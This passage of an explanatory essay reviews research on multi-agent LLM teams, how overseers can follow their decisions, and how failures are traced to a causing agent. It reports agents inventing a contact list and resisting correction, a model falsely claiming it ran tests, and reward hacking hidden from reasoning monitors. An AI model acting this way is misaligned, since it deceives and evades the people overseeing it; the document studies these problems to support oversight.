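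Across runs with eight agents that chose their own roles, Dochkina counted 5,006 different role names, and concludes that agents reinvent their specialisation for each task. Dochkina calls fixed roles an "anti-pattern" that imposes human limitations on agents that don't have them. But the count doesn't show how many kinds of work the agents did, because "security reviewer" and "security auditor" would count as two roles even if they did the same work. Teams of 64 agents produced 5,010 names, only four more than teams of eight, which may mean that the names depended on the tasks and hardly at all on who was in the team.

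Agents could also decide to do nothing, and in teams of 256 about 45% of them did. Teams of 256 scored no better than teams of 64 and cost 4.6 times as much. But they were tested on the simplest tasks, where every team scored above 0.95, so larger teams had little room to do better. Dochkina advises spending money on a better model before adding more agents.

### Did free roles cause the gain?

Sequential and Coordinator differ in what each agent can see, as well as in who picks the roles. Under Coordinator, the agents work at the same time from one agent's plan and cannot use one another's results. Under Sequential, the ninth agent can read everything the first eight have finished, so it can correct their mistakes and fill the gaps they left, whatever role it picks. Dochkina also thinks this information explains much of Sequential's success, and compares the protocol to a sports draft, in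 which each team picks players knowing who has already been picked.

The pilot supports that explanation. Agents also chose their own roles under Broadcast and Shared, but they couldn't see finished work, and both protocols scored well below Coordinator, which had a boss.

A cleaner experiment would keep the queue and the finished work, and change only whether agents choose their roles or receive them. Dochkina doesn't report that test for Sequential, but does compare free with fixed roles in teams of eight under another protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), a difference of about a third of a point out of 16. GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower with free roles (0.519 against 0.574).

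GLM-5 performed worse with free roles, but it gained about 12% when it moved from Coordinator to Sequential. That gain probably came from something other than free roles, most likely from agents being able to see finished work. For Claude, free roles may have added a small further gain.

Dochkina instead concludes from GLM-5 that self-organisation has a capability threshold, below which a model does better with a rigid structure. A model above the threshold can judge its own competence, reason through several steps and follow the protocol exactly. This is plausible, because an agent that cannot tell when it has nothing to add will probably add something anyway. Claude's agents abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8%. But one model on each side is weak evidence for a threshold, and Dochkina writes elsewhere that models below it abstain too much.

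Another of Dochkina's comparisons is even weaker evidence. Claude scored 0.689 in larger teams with fixed roles and a set pattern of communication, and 0.875 under Sequential. Dochkina takes the difference as a sign that freedom helps strong models most. But DeepSeek did worse under Sequential, scoring 0.829 compared with 0.978 in the structured teams. The two set-ups also differed in team size and tasks, so we can't infer much about roles from either result.

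All the tasks were synthetic, and models graded the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may prefer long answers, which could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to earlier work. Sequential also did much worse when the tasks involved conflicting interests and missing information, with Claude's score falling from 0.875 to 0.594. A disputed insurance claim is more like those tasks than like planning a security upgrade.

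### When a team beats a single agent

Dochkina's smallest teams had four agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the work needed a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) included single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, so each agent in a larger team had less computing power to use.

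They compared four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a program joins the answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work among the other agents and checks their results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

Teams helped most with financial analysis. A single agent scored 0.349 and a centralised team 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. Decentralised teams gained 74.5%, so having an orchestrator mattered much less than having a team. The work was easy to divide. One agent could read news about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all of this in sequence and lacked the capacity to do it thoroughly.

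Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft. The losses ranged from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up a recipe takes one step, and all the agents could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed.

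The other four benchmarks mostly showed smaller effects. Debate improved web research by 9.2%, but independent agents did 35% worse than one agent on the same questions. On software repairs, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent, although Kim and colleagues tested only 20 repairs for each combination. Across all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, centralised teams 46.3%, decentralised teams 47.7% and independent teams 37.0%. The centralised and decentralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent to reach about the same success rate.

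Once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a task's cases, adding agents tends to make the results worse, because the burden of coordination outweighs the improvement still possible. Of the paper's findings, this one held up best under statistical checks, but it has exceptions. On a benchmark of everyday office tasks, single agents already scored 62.9%, and decentralised teams still did 5.6% better.

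Kim and colleagues also found that once a team grew beyond three or four agents, each had too little budget left to reason well. Dochkina's teams of 256 lost no quality, but their budget grew with the team, their tasks were easy, and nearly half the agents in the largest teams abstained.

If Dochkina is right, a stronger model is better at choosing its own role, but it also solves more tasks alone, so it needs a team less often. The strongest models that Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Single agents have improved a great deal since then, so a team probably no longer helps with many of the tasks they tested. But people will also give agents harder tasks, and some of those will divide as naturally as financial analysis does.

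A smaller study with real models also found that teams add little when one agent can already do the work. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) gave commercial models software, legal and research tasks, with 12 runs for each arrangement. Single agents scored 92.0 for quality, and teams with a shared memory scored 94.1. Pipelines in which agents planned, solved, reviewed and combined the work scored 89.0. The shared memory improved quality slightly but cut Liu's measure of efficiency, which accounts for handoffs and checking, by almost half.

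Liu also simulated 8,000 tasks, and shared memory and a form that changed its structure to suit the task did far better than everything else. Liu had built the drawbacks of handoffs and the benefits of checking into the simulation, so its results mainly show what follows from those assumptions. Liu points out that once a mistake gets into shared memory, every agent may treat it as fact.

### What goes wrong in teams

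If fixed roles held agent teams back, many of their failures should involve roles. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures found in traces from several systems, including MetaGPT. Its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. In the paper's April 2025 version, about 42% of failures came from how people specified the task or designed the system, 37% from agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and 21% from poor checking of results.

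Breaking out of a role is one of the 14 failure types and seems to be rare. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the MAST categories, it accounts for 1.5% of failures, compared with 15.7% for repeating a step without making progress and 13.2% for acting against the agent's own reasoning. So agents mostly stay in the roles they receive. This doesn't show that the roles help, because an agent can follow its instructions perfectly in a job that nobody needed done, as the inventory checker did in Minecraft.

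MAST's percentages describe old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and should not be used as estimates for current ones. Failures also tend to have more than one cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failed run. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often successful teams make the same mistakes and recover.

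Researchers still use MAST's categories, and one recent case qualifies the good results for Sequential. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports forecasting experiments in which one pipeline's later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. Agents that can build on finished work can also trust it without checking. Letting agents criticise one another was not a sure remedy, because in another case from the same experiments, pressure to agree drove out a correct minority view.

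Someone therefore has to check the work, usually a manager. Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator did catch errors. By their measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. Counted by failed tasks, teams made roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent, so the larger figures don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. The multiplication of errors did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues allowed for the other drawbacks of coordination.

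A manager can also make good work worse. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested what happens when a manager can send work back, using newer models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote a business report about a laptop from its specifications and customer reviews. In the hierarchical version, the manager could reject any agent's work and order a revision, up to twice per run. In the flat version, the manager passed the work along and could only comment on it. Both versions covered the same 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

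A panel of five models rated the flat teams' reports as slightly more useful, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62, and slightly clearer. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Before any revision, the hierarchical teams' drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports on measures such as word variety and hedging, so the revisions probably made the reports worse. Models tend to comply with authority even when the criticism is poor, and a writer can always respond by making its claims vaguer when the manager's feedback is unclear.

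Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and harms it when the manager can only give opinions. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because both the hierarchical and flat teams got nearly all the checkable specifications right, which left little room for checking to help. The managers also differed in what they read. The hierarchical manager reviewed the whole shared record after each step, while the flat manager saw only the latest contribution. Other studies they cite have mixed results on hierarchy. One found flat teams better at common-sense and social reasoning, and another found layered teams better at questions that require combining several facts.

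The flat teams in this experiment still had fixed roles. A company could cite the experiment as a reason to remove its manager agents, but not its writer and critic agents.

### Which kinds of fluidity help

Free roles have the weakest support of the five kinds of fluidity the claims department could have. In the only direct comparison here, they helped one strong model slightly and made a weaker one noticeably worse. They make most sense for open-ended work that spans several fields, where nobody can predict which skills a task will need and the agents can recognise a gap and fill it. For repetitive work such as routine claims, the insurer already knows what needs doing, so agents gain little from working it out each time.

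The order of work matters more, because an agent can only build on results that exist. Sequential's agents could choose what they did, but they had to work in a fixed order. This is slow, since the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen. When parts of the work are independent, agents can avoid much of that delay by doing them at the same time. On an insurance claim, one agent can read the policy while another prices the damage from photographs, much as the financial analysts did. Settling and paying the claim depends on both results, so it should come afterwards, and one agent can probably do it better than three.

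Changing a team's members appears to do little harm if their duties remain after they leave, as they did in Relic. Letting agents abstain uses less compute than making all of them contribute, but more than starting fewer agents.

Whether loosening a manager's authority helps depends on what the manager can check. An agent that can compare a claimed repair with the firm's invoice should keep its power to reject the claim. If an agent only finds a report unconvincing, it may do better to comment and let the writer decide.

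These experiments barely test the boundary between one organisation and another. OneManCompany can recruit agents that strangers built, but all its agents work for the same chief executive, and the agents in the other experiments also shared a goal. An insurer's agent and a repair firm's agent have different goals. Reading the repair firm's finished estimate may help the insurer's agent price the job, or it may lead the agent to accept a figure that the firm had reason to inflate.

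## What becomes harder to see when agents choose their own roles?

Suppose the insurer's agent did accept an inflated figure. The repair firm's agent entered a £4,800 estimate for replacing a whole kitchen floor in the claim file, and the insurer paid it. A month later the head of claims hears that the water reached only one corner of the room. She wants to know who judged the estimate reasonable, and why. In the old department she would have asked the adjuster, but now she has the traces of five agents whose team dissolved within the hour.

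*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the head of claims' search could fail. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the report for the country's AI Safety Institute. Consultations for the report with insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces suggest that few companies had her problem in mid-2026. Outside software development, organisations rarely connected agents into teams on purpose. When one agent passed a customer's query to another, it usually handed over the whole original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Commercial claims agents such as Allianz's Nemo settle simple claims within set procedures. If a company loosened arrangements like these, it would take on most of the head of claims' difficulties.

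### Role names that predict little

In the old department, she could learn a lot from the word "adjuster" before she opened the file, because an adjuster's duties and limits stayed the same from month to month.

The agents' titles come with no such guarantee. One of the five called itself a "water damage estimator" and worked on the price, as its title suggests. On the next claim, an agent with the same title may only copy the repair firm's figure into the right box, while a "settlement reviewer" does the pricing. To find out who judged the estimate, she has to read what each agent did.

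There is little direct evidence on how well self-chosen names predict behaviour. The thousands of role names in Dochkina's runs suggest that what an observer learns about a name on one task is of little use on the next, although many of the names may have described the same work. An experiment by Riedl, which Reid and colleagues cite, suggests that roles can be more stable. When Riedl prompted agents to think about what the others might do, they formed goal-directed groups with stable, distinct roles that nobody had assigned. Someone who watched such a group for long enough could learn these roles, much as Freeman's careful observer could at a small meeting. But no chart would show them, and nobody would have time to learn them in a team that exists for forty minutes.

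Fixed roles also reveal omissions. If the fraud investigator's part of the old form was blank, the head of claims knew that nobody had looked for fraud. When agents decide for themselves what a claim needs, there is no blank section to show that they all overlooked a check.

### A decision spread over five contexts

Each agent works from its own context, which holds its instructions, the messages and documents it has received, and its reasoning so far. On the kitchen claim, one agent read the policy, another searched the photographs for signs of fraud, a third exchanged messages with the repair firm's agent, and the estimator worked on the price. The agent that released the money saw a figure and the note "estimate checked". No agent's context ever contained the whole decision, so no single record contains it.

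Reid and colleagues call this a distributed multi-agent state. It leads to what they call oversight illegibility, in which a reviewer can understand every log entry and still struggle to work out what the whole system did. In a human department, the adjuster and the payments clerk also know different things about a claim, but work moves in a fixed order, so a reviewer knows whom to ask. When agents choose their own roles, she has to reconstruct who gave what to whom before she can ask about reasons.

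How much a reviewer has to reconstruct depends on how the agents share their work. Under Dochkina's Sequential protocol, each agent read everything that earlier agents had finished, and a reviewer could read the same record in the same order. So this protocol, which scored best in Dochkina's pilot, may also be one of the easiest to follow. The reviewer would still see only the results, not the alternatives that each agent considered and dropped. Agents that work in parallel leave separate histories, which she would have to line up by time.

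Some of what she needs may not be in any message. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent accurately, but without a departure airport or a class of seat. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A log of the messages would contain nothing false, because the mistake was in the booking agent's assumptions. On the kitchen claim, "estimate checked" may have meant that an agent had added up the repair firm's figures, while the paying agent may have taken it to mean that somebody had compared them with the photographs.

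### Words that change their meaning

A misunderstanding like this can become a habit. In what Reid and colleagues call "shared-understanding drift", agents in a shared environment keep adapting to one another until their words, conventions and files no longer match the facts or what their principal meant. This can happen without an initial error, even if every step is reasonable. A paying agent looks at fifty earlier claims marked "checked", sees that the insurer paid them all, and concludes that checking the arithmetic is enough. A later agent then writes "checked" once it has done the arithmetic, and the department has stopped comparing estimates with photographs without anyone deciding that it should.

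Dissolving the team after each claim should slow the change in what "checked" means, because new agents start with empty contexts. But a changed meaning can survive in anything that outlasts the team, such as old claim files, shared notes or a list of precedents. Agents will probably rely on such material more if they have no job description that defines "checked".

The best-documented case in the report comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a lasting memory, and talk in a group chat. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, rather than pointing out that the list didn't exist, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof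 that the list was real. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, until a person stepped in.

These models are old, and current ones may be harder to mislead. The people watching saw what was wrong and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, so the case is poor evidence that observers lose sight of the facts. It is better evidence of how a record can become unreliable. One agent could pick up the false belief from another through the shared folder, without any message, and an auditor who opened the folder a month later would have found a plausible file with no account of where it came from. The agents also resisted correction. Reid and colleagues point out that existing tests measure how readily agents switch to a wrong answer under pressure from others, but not how firmly they keep it afterwards.

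Companies can also use the same word differently from the start. Even on a standard form, the repair firm's agent may read a box marked "authorised" as permission to begin work, while the insurer's agents read it as permission to pay. Both companies would then have complete, readable records that conflict.

### Messages that shrink into shorthand

The head of claims can at least read the word "checked". She would be worse off if the estimator had sent the paying agent abbreviations that agents had developed among themselves. People develop shorthand too, as doctors do in their notes, but a newcomer can usually ask a colleague what it means.

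As Reid and colleagues summarise it, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that the compressed signals, new conventions and role-specific shorthand that would help agents coordinate efficiently would also make their messages harder for people to read. Reid and colleagues call the result legibility collapse, a gradual drift away from natural language until people cannot interpret the messages without special tools. Audits and compliance checks would then stop working without any obvious sign. In regulated businesses such as insurance, a company may not be allowed to operate a system that nobody can read.

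Reid and colleagues expect legibility collapse mainly in open environments, where long-lived agents from many organisations meet on public infrastructure and no authority can insist on readable messages. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast. An insurer that runs all its own agents, by contrast, can require plain English and reject anything else. A team that lasts forty minutes also has little time to invent a private language, so frequent changes of membership may even help keep messages readable.

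Within a single company, training is a more likely cause of unreadable reasoning. Today's models reason in readable language because developers trained them on a vast amount of human writing, which Reid and colleagues consider "somewhat fortuitous". If developers then train a model mainly to perform well as an agent, it may gradually shift to reasoning that is efficient but unreadable. Forming new teams would not help, because each new agent would run on the same model. The insurer could do little except choose a different model.

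There are mild signs of such a change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model announced in June, describes the reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Reid and colleagues cite the Fable 5 system card for the stronger claim that the model tends to produce illegible reasoning after optimisation for performance. Anthropic's own summary describes text that is hard to read but far from a private code, and it does not attribute the difficulty to optimisation.

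### What reasoning text can and cannot show

The head of claims' best chance of learning why the estimator accepted £4,800 is to read its reasoning text, which a model writes between receiving a task and acting on it, and uses as a scratch pad. Reid and colleagues stress that this text is part of how the model works. For some tasks, a model cannot reach the answer unless certain content appears there. If the estimator had to reconcile eleven items on the repair firm's bill, its calculations are probably in the text. She might also find a sentence noting that the floor seemed mostly dry but that the firm was on the approved list, which would explain why the estimator accepted the £4,800.

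If she finds nothing like that, she has learned much less. A model's stated plan can differ from the strategy it follows, so the estimator may have accepted the figure because it resembled those in older files, and then written a sensible paragraph about floor tiles. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reasons at significant rates about being graded, and doesn't always put this into words. An agent could also hide its reasons on purpose. Even if all five agents wrote down their reasons faithfully, each would explain only its own step.

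Companies can make reasoning text less informative by trying to improve it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected to any production model, that applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

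According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the wording stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change.

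A supervisor who had only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. The reasoning was still of some use, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The figures come from one small run and are unlikely to hold elsewhere, but an insurer could easily repeat the mistake. If it trains its agents using compliance staff's scores of their reasoning, the agents may learn to write acceptable reasons without changing what they do.

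The reliability of reasoning text also varies between models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. An insurer that replaces one model with another may therefore make its logs more or less trustworthy without noticing.

### The case that agents are easier to read

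Human staff are hardly transparent either. An adjuster who approved the £4,800 might have written only two lines in the file. Nobody would have recorded her doubts or her call to the repair firm, and a month later she might have given a reason that only occurred to her when someone asked. By contrast, the five agents left a record of their messages, tool calls and pages of reasoning.

The head of claims doesn't have to read all of it herself, because models can search and summarise it. Reid and colleagues recommend tools such as Docent, which searches traces, groups similar ones, and summarises and charts them. She could ask for every claim in the past year on which agents accepted a repair firm's figure without opening the photographs. Her old department would have needed weeks to answer that question. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which funded their report,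 says in its online introduction that none of the report's failure modes are entirely new, but that agents make them happen faster and on a larger scale, with fewer opportunities for people to catch them.

This argument is largely right about scattered state. If the insurer has kept everything, bringing the pieces together is a search problem, and models are good at search. The argument is weaker on the other losses, because a search tool cannot find an assumption that no agent wrote down, or detect from the text alone that a stated reason was not the real one.

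A model that summarises the traces may also repeat the agents' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, reports that among more than 350 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the summarising model misunderstands "checked" as the paying agent did, the head of claims will get a fluent account that repeats the error.

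The insurer could measure whether the extra evidence makes up for the lost roles. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The company then records how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took and which handoffs they missed. The insurer could run this test on teams with fixed and free roles, with and without search tools, using claims whose answers it already knows. Reviewers would also need to work at their normal pace, since having too much to review is a separate problem.

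### Unrecorded, unreadable and unfaithful

The insurer needs to know why a decision is hard to follow before spending money to make it clearer. The evidence can be missing, in a form people cannot use, or clear but wrong.

| Problem | On the kitchen claim | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | The paying agent never wrote down what it took "checked" to mean | Logging what agents infer from messages, and who created each shared file on what evidence | Better search tools |
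| Recorded but unreadable | The estimator's message is a string of abbreviations, or the decision lies in pieces across five traces | Plain-language rules, translation, and tools that assemble the pieces | More logging |
| Readable but unfaithful | A clear paragraph about floor tiles hides the fact that the estimator copied an old figure | Comparing what agents wrote with what they did, and keeping scores for reasoning out of training | Clearer explanations |

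A remedy for one of these problems can cause another. The insurer could require each agent to attach a plain-language justification to any message in shorthand, and forms designed for overseers do something similar. But Reid and colleagues warn that the justification may not match the agent's reasoning. That could leave the head of claims worse off, because she knows she doesn't understand a string of abbreviations, but a false explanation gives her no reason to keep looking. Logging what agents infer has the same weakness, since it relies on their own reports.

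Comparing words with actions is the most reliable of these checks. Anthropic's list of ways in which Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers includes a case where the model said it had tested some work end to end when it had not. The statement was easy to read, but only a record of the tests could show that it was false. The same comparison can reveal that a word's meaning has drifted, even when no agent has misrepresented anything. If "checked" is supposed to involve looking at the photographs, the insurer can look up whether the agent that wrote it had opened them.

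Records of actions are most trustworthy when ordinary software makes them without relying on the agents. On the kitchen claim, the log of file access shows that only the agent looking for fraud opened the photographs, and that it did so before the repair firm's estimate arrived. So no agent compared the photographs with the estimate. The head of claims now knows what went wrong without trusting any agent's account. In the old department she would also have known who was at fault, because the adjuster was responsible for making that comparison. Here no agent was responsible for it, and any of those that handled the estimate could have done it.

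## Can a failure be traced to the agent that caused it?

The head of claims learned from the file log that no agent had compared the photographs with the estimate. To prevent the next overpayment, she also needs to know where this one started. Causal attribution means finding which agent and which step caused an outcome, not who authorised the agent. Reid and colleagues describe three ways it can fail: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. They call the third case diffuse causation.

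### Three histories of one overpayment

Quite different histories could have led the five agents to the same £4,800 payment.

Suppose the insurer stored what each agent wrote but not what it received. The estimator wrote that £4,800 was reasonable. If it had been told that the whole floor was ruined, it judged correctly from bad information, but if it had been told that one corner was wet, it made a serious mistake. The stored text would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell whether the estimator or the agent that briefed it was at fault.

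Now suppose the insurer stored everything, and the trace runs to 150 steps. The customer's form mentioned damage to one corner of the kitchen floor, but at step 31 the agent dealing with the repair firm summarised this as "kitchen floor damaged". The firm then quoted for a whole floor, the estimator priced one, and forty later steps repeated the phrase. The trace includes the original mistake, but it looks the same as the later copies. A hurried reviewer would probably pick step 150, where the insurer paid out.

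Every agent may also have done its job well. The policy agent correctly reported that the insurer pays for a new floor if it cannot match the damaged tiles. The fraud agent correctly found no sign of fraud. The agent dealing with the firm talked the price down from £5,200, the estimator correctly found that £4,800 was normal for a floor of that size, and the paying agent saw an approved figure with no warnings. Nobody asked whether these tiles could be matched, and no agent had that job. Reid and colleagues think that such an outcome can only be attributed to the participating agents together.

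### What the answer has to contain

Researchers usually set the task as follows: given the trace of a failed run, name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define "decisive" by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the trace, and let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ[i] be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly. Step i is decisive if Z(τ[i]) = 0. Several steps may pass this test, so the target is the earliest of them,

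d = min{ i : Z(τ[i]) = 0 },

together with the agent that acted at step d. On the 150-step trace, a correct summary at step 31 would have prevented the overpayment. A more careful estimate later on would have prevented it too, but step 31 came first.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would give a different answer for the same trace, because they look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they treat the run as recoverable until that agent misses it, and they blame that agent. If the estimator was supposed to check the extent of the damage, they would name the estimator. Their rule depends on knowing which agent had a duty to check, and a team that invents its own roles may not have assigned that duty to anyone.

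Agent-level accuracy is the share of failures for which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it identifies the exact step. Identifying the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps. On the kitchen claim, a random guess has a one in five chance of picking the right agent and a one in 150 chance of picking the right step. A reviewer who wrongly picks step 45 still gets the agent right if the agent that wrote step 45 also wrote the step that caused the failure.

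Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, but it is less useful when agents are temporary. The insurer cannot correct an agent that no longer exists, but it can change whatever led to the bad summary at step 31.

### How often methods find the cause

Most of this research starts from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, and experts agreed on the responsible agent and decisive step in each. There are 126 short runs by teams that software assembled for the task, and 58 longer runs by a team that people designed. Early methods did badly. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, a model shown the whole trace and asked for the cause found the right agent in 60% of the short runs and 48% of the long ones, but the exact step in only 16% and 5%, about as often as random guessing.

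Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with direct prompts and no special method. Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 51% of short runs and 36% of long ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well. But the results depend heavily on how a model receives the trace. In *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in only 3% of the long runs when it was given each trace all at once. The paper's own method, which follows handoffs and repeated content back from the final result to pick out the relevant steps, raised that to 33% and used slightly fewer tokens than the whole trace.

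The table compares results from three benchmarks of failures that occurred naturally, with Who&When divided into its two parts.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | Tested by | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 126 | 9 | Luo and colleagues | 71% | 52% |
| Who&When, long runs | 58 | 52 | Luo and colleagues | 66% | 33% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | about 27 | Chen and colleagues | 67% | 33% |
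| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 | Its creators | 51% | 24% |

For Who&When and TraceElephant, the methods also received the correct answer to the original task, which an insurer investigating a disputed claim may not have. Without that answer, the exact-step figure for TraceElephant falls from 33% to 28%.

Longer traces seem to be harder, but nobody has measured how much of the difficulty comes from length itself. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods with the same model on Who&When and on their own, much longer traces. Exact-step accuracy was 30–36% on Who&When and 3–13% on LongRCA. In LongRCA, the original error typically came 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how the agents worked. Liao and colleagues divided the long Who&When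 runs into six groups by length and found that their method's exact-step accuracy did not drop much in the longer groups, but each group contained only about ten runs.

Scores are much higher on errors that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures. It found the exact step for 91% of the planted errors in text traces, but only 27% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. It still found 87% of the planted errors when the content words were hidden, so it may have learned to recognise how a planted step is written more than what went wrong.

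Duan and colleagues also tested the program on agent frameworks it had not been trained on. It found 49% of the planted errors, the same share as always choosing the last step would have found. If an insurer's teams keep changing, a program trained on last month's failures might therefore do poorly on this month's teams.

### Following an error backwards and forwards

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, found the exact step that caused the failure in 50% of the short Who&When runs and 33% of the long ones. It used an old model, GPT-4o, and had no access to the correct answers. The 150-step kitchen claim can illustrate its five stages.

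EMFA first has a model write down what a successful result would have to satisfy, using only the customer's request. In this case, the requirement is payment for repairing the water damage. The model then searches the last five steps for the one that delivered the result and finds the payment at step 150. The failure became visible at this step, but EMFA doesn't assume the step caused it and uses it only as a starting point.

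Next, the model divides the trace into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier steps. The paying agent used the estimator's approval, the estimator used the firm's quote, and the firm's quote depended on the summary at step 31.

In the third stage, EMFA follows these links back from the payment to collect every step that fed into it. It then goes through those steps in order, and the model marks where an error first appears, where agents pass it on or change it, and where anyone corrects it. Here, the error first appears at step 31, and the quote and the estimate carry it forward. EMFA separately searches for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without making progress.

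The model then chooses up to two suspected causes from the chain of errors and up to two from the loops. For the kitchen claim, these might be the summary and the estimator's approval.

Finally, the model assesses whether the smallest possible correction to each suspect would have prevented the failure. Here, correcting either one would have. EMFA's tie-breaking rules favour the step that introduced an error over later steps that only repeated it, so EMFA attributes the failure to step 31 and the agent dealing with the repair firm.

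On long runs, EMFA's accuracy depends mostly on tracing the chain of errors. When Liao and colleagues removed that step and left only the search for loops, EMFA found the exact step in one of the 58 long runs. The search for loops mattered more on short runs, where removing it cut accuracy from 50% to 33%. EMFA still depends on the model detecting the original mistake. If the model treats "kitchen floor damaged" as a fair summary of the customer's form, EMFA won't flag step 31 as a possible cause.

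### Does every failure have one decisive step?

All these scores assume a single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by having three experts independently examine 289 failed runs. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and nobody told them which strategy the agents should have followed. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as causing the failure, all three marked only 16%, and just one expert marked 56%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good plan. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

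Stricter instructions might have helped these experts agree more often, but LongRCA suggests that instructions are only part of the problem. Its annotators had a detailed definition of the original error and practised on 100 traces. When two annotators labelled the same trace, they chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of cases, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but a method that scores 24% on LongRCA is still judged against labels that trained people often disagreed about.

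In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. They ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had marked them, then scored models on how closely their rankings matched this one, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by a human-designed team and 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. This shows that models can pick out steps worth examining, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a cause, because a model gets credit for including several plausible steps and doesn't have to choose one.

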